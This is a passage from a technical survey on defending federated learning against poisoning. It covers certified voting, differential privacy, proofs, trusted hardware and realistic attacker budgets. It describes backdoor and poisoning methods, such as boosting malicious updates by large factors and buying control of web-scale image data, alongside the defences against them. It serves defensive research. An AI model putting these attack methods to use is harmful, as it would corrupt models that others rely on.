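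Training a separate model on each small group of clients works poorly when the clients' data differ. If there are five types of client, each holding a different two of the ten digits, a random group of five clients contains all five types only about 4% of the time, so nearly every model misses some digits. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) deliberately mixes the types within each group. Each client first trains briefly and sends one update. The server sorts these updates into clusters, which roughly match the types, and builds each group from one client of every cluster.

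They tested this on MNIST with 100 clients in 20 groups. When each client held 50 images, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for random groups, and above 60% with nine, compared with three. Nine is close to the maximum because 20 votes can never certify a prediction against more than ten corrupted groups. Grouping similar clients together gave only 27% accuracy even without an attacker, because no model learned to tell one client type's digits from another's.

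However, the proof requires that attackers cannot influence which groups honest clients join, which is why Levine and Feizi's rule assigns each example without reference to the others. In CARVY-FL, a false first update can shift the clusters and move honest clients between groups. One attacker might then change several votes, but the certificate is calculated as if each attacker could change only one. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence which cluster they themselves join, and call this a disadvantage compared with random grouping.

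### Hiding each client's effect in noise

Differential privacy limits influence within a single model. Let $M$ be a training method that uses random noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that differ in one client. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

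With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one client can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Cryptographers designed differential privacy so that nobody could tell from a model whether a particular person's data went into it. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that it also protects against poisoning, since a participant whose presence is almost undetectable cannot have changed the model much.

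A federated server usually limits what any client can change by clipping every update to a fixed length and adding random noise to the sum, in proportion to that length. Clipping alone is not enough, because attackers can still control where training stops, as Hoang proved for linear models. Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri already use differential privacy to protect users, and other researchers have combined it with robust aggregation.

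The protection weakens quickly when clients collude. To get from honest data to data with $f$ malicious clients, replace one client at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds at most $\delta$, and later replacements multiply the earlier additions too. After $f$ steps the bound is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{f\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta\,\frac{e^{f\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

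Suppose that training on honest data would produce a harmful model 1% of the time, and ignore $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one attacker can raise that to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 47 attackers, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With $\varepsilon = 1$, five attackers are enough to make the bound exceed 100%. When Ma and colleagues attacked two private learning methods, they succeeded once they could poison enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound permits. Either the protection is better than the theorem guarantees, or stronger attacks exist.

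Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this bound into certificates for individual predictions. Let $F_a$ be the model's confidence in its first choice and $F_b$ its confidence in the second, both averaged over the randomness of training. With $\delta = 0$, $f$ attackers can at most divide $F_a$ by $e^{f\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_b$ by the same factor. The first choice therefore stays ahead if

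$$f < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_a}{F_b}$$

For confidences of 0.8 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prediction's certificate covers ten malicious clients. Halving $\varepsilon$ would double that number if the confidences stayed the same, but it also requires more noise. If the noise brought the confidences to 0.4 and 0.3, the certificate would cover only two clients. In the experiments, moderate privacy helped but very strong privacy did harm. Certificates also shrank when clients' data differed more, because the models became less accurate.

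The guarantee does not apply to any single model, because the confidences are averages over all the models that training might have produced. To use the guarantee, a server must train several models and average their predictions, which removes much of the advantage over voting.

### How much poison any method can withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, think that no method could tolerate far more poison than voting does. They conjecture that if even the best possible learner needs $q$ clean examples to get a certain input right, no method trained on $m$ examples can withstand more than about $m/q$ poisoned ones on that input, up to a constant factor. This limit varies by input. For example, a handwritten 1 takes fewer examples to learn than an 8, so it should also take more poison to corrupt.

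The conjecture has been proved for three simple kinds of problem. In one, the learner can only memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated inputs, all equally common, each with its own label. The learner can discover an input's label only from examples of that input, and it needs on the order of 1,000 examples to be likely to see that input at all. Examples of any one input make up only a thousandth of the data, so an attacker who replaces that share can remove all the evidence of its label.

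If two possible worlds would produce data that differ in a share $s$ of cases, a learner needs on the order of $1/s$ examples to tell them apart. An attacker who changes a share $s$ of the data can make one world look like the other.

Voting comes close to this limit. If $m$ examples are split into groups of $q$, with one model trained on each group, most of the $m/q$ models will be right, so the vote withstands some fixed fraction of $m/q$ changes. If the conjecture is true, only learners that need less data can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically altered copies of the training images, a standard way to learn more from few examples. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached the same accuracy with half as many images, which allowed twice as many groups and roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could withstand.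 On German traffic signs, that number tripled.

The conjecture has no general proof, and a constant factor can be large in practice. It also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, since the poison that changes one prediction may do nothing to another. Levine and Feizi's figures are also conservative, because the attacker can choose a new set of nine changes for every test image. An attacker who has to poison the data once, before anyone uses the model, may do much less harm.

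### What certificates cost

In a CIFAR-10 comparison with 1,000 clients and no attacker, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that voting among groups of clients was 12.4 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median, which gives no certificate, was only 2.4 points less accurate. The researchers judged the lower accuracy and extra memory of certified methods to be obstacles to using them in real systems.

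The other certified method in that comparison, *CRFL* (2021), lost 22.5 points. It clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them during training, then predicts from noisy copies of the finished model. Its guarantee is also narrower than voting's. Cao and colleagues point out that it holds only against one backdoor attack, and only if attackers change their data by a limited amount. A malicious client can change all its data, so they put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero if even one client is malicious.

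Voting adds little work for clients during training. Each client helps train its group's model instead of one trained on everyone, and in the MNIST tests a small group's model was finished in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a model trained on everyone. After training, however, someone has to store 500 models and run every input through all of them. If predictions happen on the phone, the phone has to store them.

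Later results are better, but none repeats the 2022 comparison. In tests on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Nakada and colleagues roughly doubled the number of malicious clients that a vote can withstand. The largest figures come from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts a large model already trained on images and text to a new task, using a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-FS, a test of learning from few photographs, its method kept a certified accuracy of 96% with three poisoned examples, compared with 72% for the best earlier method and 60% for Deep Partition Aggregation.

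This fits the lethal dose conjecture, since a model that already recognises most objects needs very few examples to learn a new category. But the certificate covers only the examples used for adaptation, not the earlier training, which for such models usually relies on web data.

### Large datasets, rare facts and language models

A certificate for nine changes gives no guarantee against ten, so the operator needs some reason to believe that attackers control no more than nine examples. On the web they can control far more. Carlini and colleagues, for example, could have bought control of 40,000 images in LAION-400M. To certify even a unanimous vote against 40,000 corrupted groups, a trainer would need about 80,000 groups of 5,000 images each. The trainer could use fewer groups by treating every domain name as a client and keeping all its images in one group, because an attacker who bought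 ten domains could then change at most ten votes.

A certified answer can also be wrong. If most honest contributors share a mistake, that mistake wins the vote by a wide margin and so receives a large certificate.

Limiting everyone's influence also limits what a model can learn from a few honest people. If ten web pages describe a flood in a small village, splitting the training data into 50 groups puts those pages in ten groups at most, so at least 40 of the 50 models vote without having been trained on them. Differential privacy has the same effect, because adding one client's data can only slightly increase the chance that a model repeats something only that client knows. If the lethal dose conjecture is right, no method avoids this, because an attacker who controls a similar number of pages can change whatever a model can learn only from those ten.

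Much of the value of a large language model lies in such rare facts, and voting takes especially heavy computation for models of that size. Cao and colleagues tested it on text with a small next-word model for 80,000 Reddit users in 500 groups. They consider 500 models practical because the server can compress them and run them in parallel. With a large language model, the operator would have to train 500 very large models, each on a five-hundredth of the text, and run all of them for every word. A long reply is also harder to certify than a single label. One changed word can alter everything after it, so the certificate for the whole reply is only as large as the smallest certificate for any of its words.

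## The case for checking contributions without seeing them

Somebody has to enforce a limit on each client's influence. If the server shortens long updates, it has to see them, and researchers have reconstructed private training examples from individual updates. If the clients shorten their own updates, a malicious client won't. Cryptographers and hardware designers want every client to send evidence that it followed the rules, in a form the server can check without seeing the update.

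### Why a server cannot filter a sum

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, which cancel when the server adds up what it has received. Every pair of clients first agrees on a secret seed, from which both generate the same mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and 100. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 25. They send

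$$2+40+17=59, \qquad 3-40+25=-12, \qquad 100-17-25=58$$

The masked values add up to 105, the sum of the true updates. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value could stand for any update. To unmask the first client's update, the server would need the seeds that client shares with both of the others. If a phone lost its connection, its masks would stay in the total, so clients give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. The remaining clients can use these pieces to work out the missing masks.

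If three clients send 2, 3 and 100, the total is 105 and the median is 3. If all three send 35, the total is still 105, but the median is 35. A server that has only the total cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot calculate the median. Other rules that need the separate updates, such as Krum, fail for the same reason.

Cryptographers can compute a median on hidden numbers, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the general methods for this too resource-intensive for federated learning. Checks need far fewer resources if every client splits its update between two servers that never share what they receive. However, people in the industry told the researchers that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. *RoFL* therefore uses a single server and a simpler check.

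### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In RoFL, each client proves to the server that its update lies within a bound. It first commits to every number $w$ in the update by publishing

$$c = g^{w}h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a random number. Nobody can work out $w$ from $c$, and the client cannot later pretend that it committed to a different number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. RoFL uses the cancelling masks as the random numbers $r$, so when the server multiplies all the commitments, the masks vanish and it can recover the total. The client adds a proof that each committed number is in the permitted range.

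If the bound is 5, the clients with updates 2 and 3 can prove that they comply, but the client with 100 cannot. That client can still send 5, which makes the mean 3.33 instead of the 2.5 that the two honest clients would have had alone. If it sends −5, the mean is 0. In both cases the server receives three valid proofs. A tighter bound would reduce how far the attacker can shift the mean, but honest clients with unusual data would have to shrink their updates too.

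Lycklama and colleagues tested which backdoors a bound on the length of updates prevents. Without a bound, a single client among the 30 or 40 in a round could plant a backdoor in one attempt by multiplying its update by 30 on handwritten digits or 100 on CIFAR-10 photographs. A bound stopped this, and with a suitable bound even an attacker who took part in every round failed to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones, while accuracy on other images hardly fell. The bound did much less against attacks on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Honest updates outweigh a short false one when many clients hold the kind of image under attack, as they do with ordinary sevens. Few or no honest clients hold the rare images, so their updates do little to counteract the attacker's.

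The proofs take a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers, a fast computer takes about two and a half minutes to create them, and a weaker one about eight. The server then spends 19 to 20 seconds on each client, and each client uploads 51 MB, 48 times as much as without protection. At that rate, each phone training a keyboard model with ten million parameters would have to upload about 2 GB per round.

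One shortcut is to check only a random sample of the numbers. The client must commit to all of them before it learns which ones the server will check. If at least 0.5% of them break the bound, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses every violation is less than 1 in 100 million, however large the model is. Sampling cuts the fast computer's time from 154 seconds to 9, but the upload stays the same size. A client that exaggerates one number in 262,000 would usually escape detection, although Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few numbers would have to be extremely sophisticated.

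Sampling does not work when the server wants to bound the length of the whole update, which depends on the sum of squares. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 97 and the squared length may be at most 25. The square of 14 is 196, which counts as 2, so an update containing a 14 could appear to comply. The sum of squares is therefore reliable only if the client also proves that every number is small. Clients can reduce this work by training within a smaller random set of directions, which leaves fewer numbers to check but lowers accuracy somewhat. The table shows results for 48 clients training a network of 273,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. The times for the two full checks are extrapolations.

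| What each client proves | Accuracy | Seconds per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 21 | 1 |
| Every number is within the bound | 85% | 2,216 | 24 |
| A random sample is within the bound | 85% | 131 | 24 |
| The whole update is within a length | 85% | 2,250 | 36 |
| The same, with compressed updates | 82% | 208 | 5 |

For a text model that already took 881 seconds per round, the sampled check added only about a quarter to that time. The relative slowdown is therefore smallest where training is slow.

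### Using other clients as inspectors

A single invalid update in RoFL spoils the total, so the server has to abandon the round and start again with other clients. An attacker who keeps sending invalid updates can stop training. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) removes the invalid updates and keeps the rest. It also supports many more kinds of check than RoFL.

EIFFeL relies on secret sharing. Suppose a client's update is 5. The client picks a random line that starts at 5, such as $5+3x$, and gives four other clients the values 8, 11, 14 and 17, the heights of the line at 1, 2, 3 and 4. One value reveals nothing about the update, because a line through it could start anywhere, but any two determine the line. If one of the four clients reports 12 instead of 11, the other three values still lie on one line, so the server can tell which report is wrong. With $m$ malicious clients,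 the system uses curves that take $m+1$ values to determine, and it can correct the false reports as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. If between a third and half are malicious, it can still detect invalid updates but can't remove them.

The client distributes a proof in the same way, and the other clients jointly check it under the server's supervision. Each of them then adds up its pieces of the valid updates and sends the server only that sum. The server reconstructs the total from these sums.

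The server may choose any public check that it can write as additions and multiplications on one update. It can require, for example, that the update lie close to one computed from reference data, which makes some of the methods based on trusted examples compatible with secrecy. The median and Krum remain out of reach, because they compare clients' updates with one another. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write the result as

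$$U = \sum_{i \in H} u_i + \sum_{i \in M'} u_i$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $M'$ the malicious clients whose updates pass the check. The second sum stays in the model. Since the check is public, attackers can test their updates against it before sending them. The first sum also depends on an assumption, which is that every honest update passes. An honest client whose update would fail can find this out for itself and has no reason to take part.

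For updates of 1,000 numbers, a round took 2.4 seconds with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and 10.4 seconds with 250 clients. Because the work grows with the square of the number of clients, a Gboard round of 6,500 phones would take about two hours, even with such short updates. The networks in the tests had 60,000 to 273,000 parameters, so the clients had to compress their updates first. On handwritten digits, the model was still as accurate as one trained with the same check on visible updates. On CIFAR-10, compression to 10,000 numbers lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, and each round took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB per client. The server also used 10,000 reference examples to set its thresholds, far more than the 100 that FLTrust needed.

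### Proving how a client trained

A bound restricts what a client sends, while trusted hardware can show how the client produced it. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement of which program is running, a procedure called attestation. If every client ran its training this way, a client could no longer invent an update.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in earlier systems of this kind. The signed statement usually describes the program at the start, so it provides little evidence of what happened in later rounds. The program's memory also holds secret keys, and attackers have repeatedly extracted such secrets indirectly, for example by measuring how a processor behaves. With a stolen key, a client can forge its statements.

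The proposed alternative, called an exclave, protects a program from interference but does not try to keep its memory secret. A separate security chip holds the only key that must stay secret. After every training step, the chip signs a record containing hashes, or short fingerprints, of the input, the program and the output. An auditor links these records into a graph and checks that the model the server sent has the same hash as the model the client started with, and so on through every round. A record will be missing if a client skips a required step, such as adding noise for privacy, and the hash of the data will change if the client swaps its dataset partway through.

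In this system the clients and the server prove to the auditor what they did. The auditor may be another participant, a customer or a regulator, and doesn't need to see the data. The guarantee holds however many participants are malicious, but it depends on the hardware maker being trustworthy and on nobody physically extracting the key from the chip. The system detects violations only after they happen.

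Guo and colleagues trained six models of up to 124 million parameters with four clients on rented servers. Protection slowed training by less than 12%, and checking the records of 100 simulated clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. Both overheads are far lower than those of cryptographic proofs, but the exclave as designed needs changes to the processor's built-in software that only the manufacturer can make. The prototype imitated the exclave on existing AMD processors, with slightly weaker security. The design suits a group of hospitals or banks better than it suits phones.

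### Proving what the server did

Robust aggregation rules protect a model from clients, but only if the server applies them. A dishonest server could leave out a competitor's data and claim the filter removed it. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues have the server prove to clients and outside auditors that it excluded outliers by a published rule and correctly averaged the rest.

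They chose the rule to suit the proof. Sorting numbers for a median takes different steps depending on which number is larger, and a zero-knowledge proof has to hide those steps by allowing for every possible case. In their system, each client instead rescales its update to a fixed length before submitting it. The server checks the length, adds up the rescaled updates, and keeps each update $w_i$ whose cosine with the sum $\bar{w}$ reaches a published threshold $\theta$. Division and square roots are also awkward to prove, so the server shows the equivalent

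$$\langle \bar{w}, w_i\rangle \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle \bar{w}, w_i\rangle^2 \ge \theta^2\,\lVert \bar{w}\rVert^2\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2$$

Each client publishes commitments to its update on a public board from which nobody can delete anything, so the server can't leave a submission out of the calculation unnoticed. The proof hides which clients the server excluded and how many. This gives attackers, who know the threshold, less feedback for crafting updates close to it. The drawback is that a hospital whose update is excluded because its patients are unusual will never find out.

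The server still sees all the updates, a problem Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left aside. Their system hides updates only from the other clients and the public, and it assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

Across six attacks on three datasets, with 20 or 30 clients, the rule lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without attackers. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. An earlier rule by some of the same researchers lost only 1.8 but is impractical to prove, so restricting the server to provable operations reduced accuracy by about one point. The proofs took minutes to create and check. They occupied hundreds of megabytes, and their size grows with the number of parameters times the number of clients.

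*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the case where a trainer holds all the data in one place and wants to prove to anyone which examples a training run used and which it did not. The software records a fingerprint of the model and of the data before and after every step, and links the records so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. It then repeats a randomly chosen 1% of the steps and compares the results. If a trainer inserts 300 false steps, and repeating a false step always exposes it, the chance that none is caught is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A single false step would go undetected 99% of the time.

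This made training a two-billion-parameter language model on two processors at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma say that zero-knowledge proofs of the same steps are usually too slow. Their practical system is faster because it relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine. It assumes that the trainer can't copy the program's secrets or imitate the program, which is a weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof or a separate chip.

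Such a record would be useful after somebody discovers a poisoned source. The trainer could show that a model was never trained on it, or would have to admit that it was.

### Valid proofs about false data

None of these systems can check whether the data are true. Suppose the broken temperature sensor from the earlier example reports −20 degrees and its owner trains on that reading exactly as the protocol requires. The hash matches, the chip signs the record, the update may well lie within the bound, and every proof is valid. Guo and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect data poisoned before training.

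Proofs of correct training still restrict an attacker. The attacker can send only updates that some set of examples would produce, and cannot change those examples between rounds to suit the model's progress. Attestation can also show that a client cleaned its data. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a program that removes abusive text took 257 seconds per client and added 2% to the cost of training. The attestation proves that the program ran, but the program removes only text it recognises as abusive.

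Verification could begin earlier, when the data is recorded. A thermometer or camera with its own signing key could show which device recorded a value and that nobody had altered it since. This would stop people from typing in invented readings and make fake clients more expensive, because each one would need its own device. But a thermometer next to a heater will still sign misleading readings, and a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. Many kinds of training data don't come from a sensor. When an annotator says that one reply is better than another, a signature can prove only who said it.

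Provenance records, which document where data came from and who changed it, have the same limit, because a proof can make the record reliable but the source may still be dishonest. The records would still let a trainer remove everything from a source that turned out to be hostile, or count all the pages of one website as a single contributor. Guo and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the provenance of their data, and that the public currently has to take these descriptions on trust.

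Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a related tool for counting contributors. A suitable group signature lets a client prove that it is a registered member and has submitted only once in the current round, without revealing which member it is. This prevents one member from posing as many, provided that whoever registers the members has not registered the same person more than once.

### Adding noise that mostly cancels

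Secure aggregation hides individual updates so completely that the server can't filter them. CafCor, an algorithm from Allouah and colleagues' 2025 work on untrusted participants, instead sends the server each update separately, with enough noise to protect its owner but not so much that filtering becomes useless. The guarantee covers a server that tries to infer clients' data, even if malicious clients give it the seeds they know. It doesn't cover a server that deviates from the protocol, for example by cheating in the aggregation.

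Each honest client $i$ shortens its gradient $g_i$ to at most a fixed length $C$ and adds two kinds of noise:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i + z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = -z_{ji}$$

Clients $i$ and $j$ generate the noise $z_{ij}$ from a shared seed, and it cancels in the sum as a mask does. Each client $i$ also adds its own noise $z_i$, which does not cancel. Clients then average their noisy gradients over time, using the momentum technique described earlier.

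Suppose there are 100 clients and each update needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 to be private. If all the noise were independent, the noise in the mean of the updates would have a standard deviation of 0.1. In CafCor, each client can add 99 noises, one shared with each other client, and one of its own, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their combined standard deviation is 1, so each update is as well hidden as before. In the mean, the shared noises cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.01. If five clients are malicious and leave out their halves of the shared noise, the noise in the mean of the honest clients' updates has a standard deviation of about 0.025, a quarter of what it would be with independent noise.

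The server combines the noisy updates with a version of the filtering procedure described earlier. The standard filter requires a bound on how much honest updates vary, which the server can't determine here. This version repeatedly reduces the weights of outlying updates until the total weight falls below $n-2f$. It then returns the weighted mean from the pass in which the updates' largest variance in any direction was smallest. This takes at most $2f$ passes.

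For losses with a single, well-defined minimum and fewer than half of the clients malicious, Allouah and colleagues proved that after long training the excess loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(f+1)\,D\,C^2\log(1/\delta)}{n^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f\,C^2\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{n}\,G_{\max}^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the differential privacy (smaller values give more protection), and $G_{\max}^2$ measures how much honest clients differ in the direction where they differ most. Without malicious clients, only the part of the first term that does not contain $f$ remains, which comes from privacy alone. Without privacy noise, only the last term remains, which comes from requiring robustness when clients differ. The rest arises only when training must be both private and robust, because malicious clients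 prevent some of the noise from cancelling and the noise makes malicious updates harder to recognise.

When there are more parameters than clients, the first term is larger than the second. A fully trusted server that added the noise itself would have an error of the order of $D/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, and clients that trusted nobody and shared no seeds would have $D/(n\varepsilon^2)$. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor's first term is six times the trusted server's error, compared with 100 times for clients that trust nobody. This advantage depends on there being few attackers. If a tenth of the clients are always malicious, CafCor's error is about a tenth of the error without shared seeds, however many clients join. Replacing the filter with the trimmed mean would make the proven bound $n$ times worse.

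Allouah and colleagues trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 100 clients whose data came from a single source. With five clients carrying out the *A Little Is Enough* attack, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST digits and 72% on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, the same as ordinary private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Without shared seeds, accuracy reached about 30% at best. When the malicious clients revealed their seeds to the server, honest clients had to add more noise, and accuracy on MNIST fell by eight percentage points. Such collusion lowered accuracy further when there were ten malicious clients.

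A separate test compared the filter with other rules on less similar data, with a trusted server adding the noise. With ten honest and five malicious clients on MNIST, the filter reached about 90% accuracy when the malicious clients swapped labels, almost the same as without an attack. The best of the trimmed mean and the two kinds of median reached just over 50%.

These results support the claim that privacy and robustness can coexist "without sacrificing utility" only in comparison with other private training. An accuracy of 83% is low for MNIST. Lycklama and colleagues reached 99% without privacy noise, although they used a different network design and more rounds. The privacy guarantee was also weak. The main MNIST tests used an $\varepsilon$ of 26 to 28, and at 26.4 one client's participation can make an outcome up to 290 billion times more likely. Real attacks may achieve far less,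 but a guarantee with practical meaning would need much more noise. The first two terms of the error grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so lowering $\varepsilon$ from 26.4 to 2.64 would multiply them by 100.

CafCor needs no computationally heavy proofs, and each pair of clients exchanges a seed only once, before training. For 100 hospitals, that means 4,950 seeds. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones would need about 21 million, and because the phones change between rounds, they would have to exchange new seeds almost every time.

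## The case that deployed systems face too few attackers to matter

Most of the defences described so far reduce accuracy or take extra computation, and many require the server to see each client's update. Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google, think that operators of large federated systems can do without most of these defences. They argue that other researchers assume too many attackers. In papers on attacks that lower overall accuracy, the attacker typically controls up to 25% of clients, and in papers on defences, up to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

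### What an attacker would have to control

To falsify updates, an attacker has to take over a phone's software. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, and the attacker must then break into each one. The attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of malware-controlled devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker then has to evade antivirus software and pay engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app or its training task changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's developer might reach a tenth of the phones or more, but could probably also take over the server, and then no defence run by the server would help.

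The researchers sort attackers by whether they falsify updates or only data, whether they know the current model, and whether they adapt during training. They consider two of the eight combinations realistic. In the first, the attacker knows nothing about the model and poisons the data on up to 0.1% of phones before training starts. In the second, the attacker controls the software on up to 0.01% of phones, sees the model whenever the server picks one of those phones, and adapts the false updates to it. These percentages are informed guesses based on surveys and on discussions among specialists.

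### What so few attackers did to accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated both kinds of attacker on three datasets, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). Each data poisoner had 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, whereas an honest FEMNIST or CIFAR-10 client had about 20 to 50 correctly labelled ones. The attackers who falsified updates trained the model to raise the loss, then made the resulting update as large as the server's defence would allow. Plain averaging allows updates of any size, so against it they multiplied the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

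The table shows the accuracy they report for plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients in total | Clients per round | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% falsify updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures need some caution because the same paper elsewhere gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from poisoned data and two from falsified updates, which reverses the order of the two attacks. The last column is also partly hypothetical. A share of 0.01% is three or four attackers among FEMNIST's 34,000 clients, but half an attacker on Purchase and a tenth of one on CIFAR-10, so those two results can only apply to larger populations.

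The results are clearer for the robust rules tested, which were norm clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. With attackers in the realistic ranges, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any dataset. In most settings, the loss stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients falsifying updates, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm clipping lost less than five points.

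They still recommend clipping, because it takes hardly more computation than averaging. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, so a round with 5,000 clients requires about 12.5 million comparisons of very long vectors. The more elaborate rules also did not always do better under heavy attack. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping did.

An even simpler defense against poisoned data is to cap the number of examples each client may train on. The app can enforce the cap, because an attacker who only poisons data does not control the app's code. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 1% of clients had a negligible effect on plain averaging, even when each attacker had 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client.

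### How random selection thins out attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the way the server picks clients. If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server picks $n$ clients at random, the chance that a round contains at least one attacker is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.01% and 50 clients per round, 0.5% of rounds, or one in 200, include at least one malicious client.

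Chen and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to earlier attacks, many of which assume that several malicious clients take part in every round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, about 70 of the 100 would have to be malicious for at least four to be picked in 99% of rounds. Other attacks assume that a malicious client takes part in several consecutive rounds, but the chance that the server picks a particular client in five consecutive rounds is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

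That last figure is for a single client, and a group does much better. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds is about 13%. Random selection also makes attackers half or more of the participants in about one round in 1,500, and in such a round no guarantee for the median or Krum applies.

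Selection also leaves the attackers' average share of the updates at $p$, however many clients the server picks. It does change how often a round has no attackers, which becomes less common as rounds get larger. A Gboard round has 6,500 phones, so if 0.01% of the population falsified updates, 48% of rounds would contain at least one attacker.

This matters a great deal for plain averaging, since a single enormous update ruins the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that learning stops as soon as the server picks one such attacker. But they score each run by the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so the collapse does not lower the score. On FEMNIST the model would usually have trained for 100 rounds or more before the first attack. With rounds as large as Gboard's, the server would pick the first attacker after about two. An operator who noticed the collapse could go back to a saved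 model, but could not keep doing so every other round. The study therefore gives good reason to trust clipping in a large system, but little reason to trust plain averaging.

Google uses clipping, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend against poisoning. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that all of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction had by then a differential privacy guarantee, which depends on clipping. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers.

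### The price of a tenth of a percent

The example of 250 million phones assumes that all of the app's users train one model. Gboard trains separate models for different languages and regions, and Xu and colleagues estimate that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices are available for each. The table shows how many phones an attacker would need for a given share of the devices and what they would cost at $25 each, excluding the cost of breaking into them.

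| Phones in the population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 80 ($2,000) | 800 ($20,000) | 8,000 ($200,000) | 200,000 ($5 million) |
| 16.6 million | 1,660 ($41,500) | 16,600 ($415,000) | 166,000 ($4.2 million) | 4.15 million ($104 million) |
| 1 billion | 100,000 ($2.5 million) | 1 million ($25 million) | 10 million ($250 million) | 250 million ($6.3 billion) |

Almost no one could afford a quarter of the phones. But in the smallest of these populations, a 1% share costs about as much as a house, and 1% is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. Their robust rules withstood 1% in most settings, so the conclusion that attackers are too few to matter still holds for systems that have such a rule, but it is less secure for a small language on a system without one.

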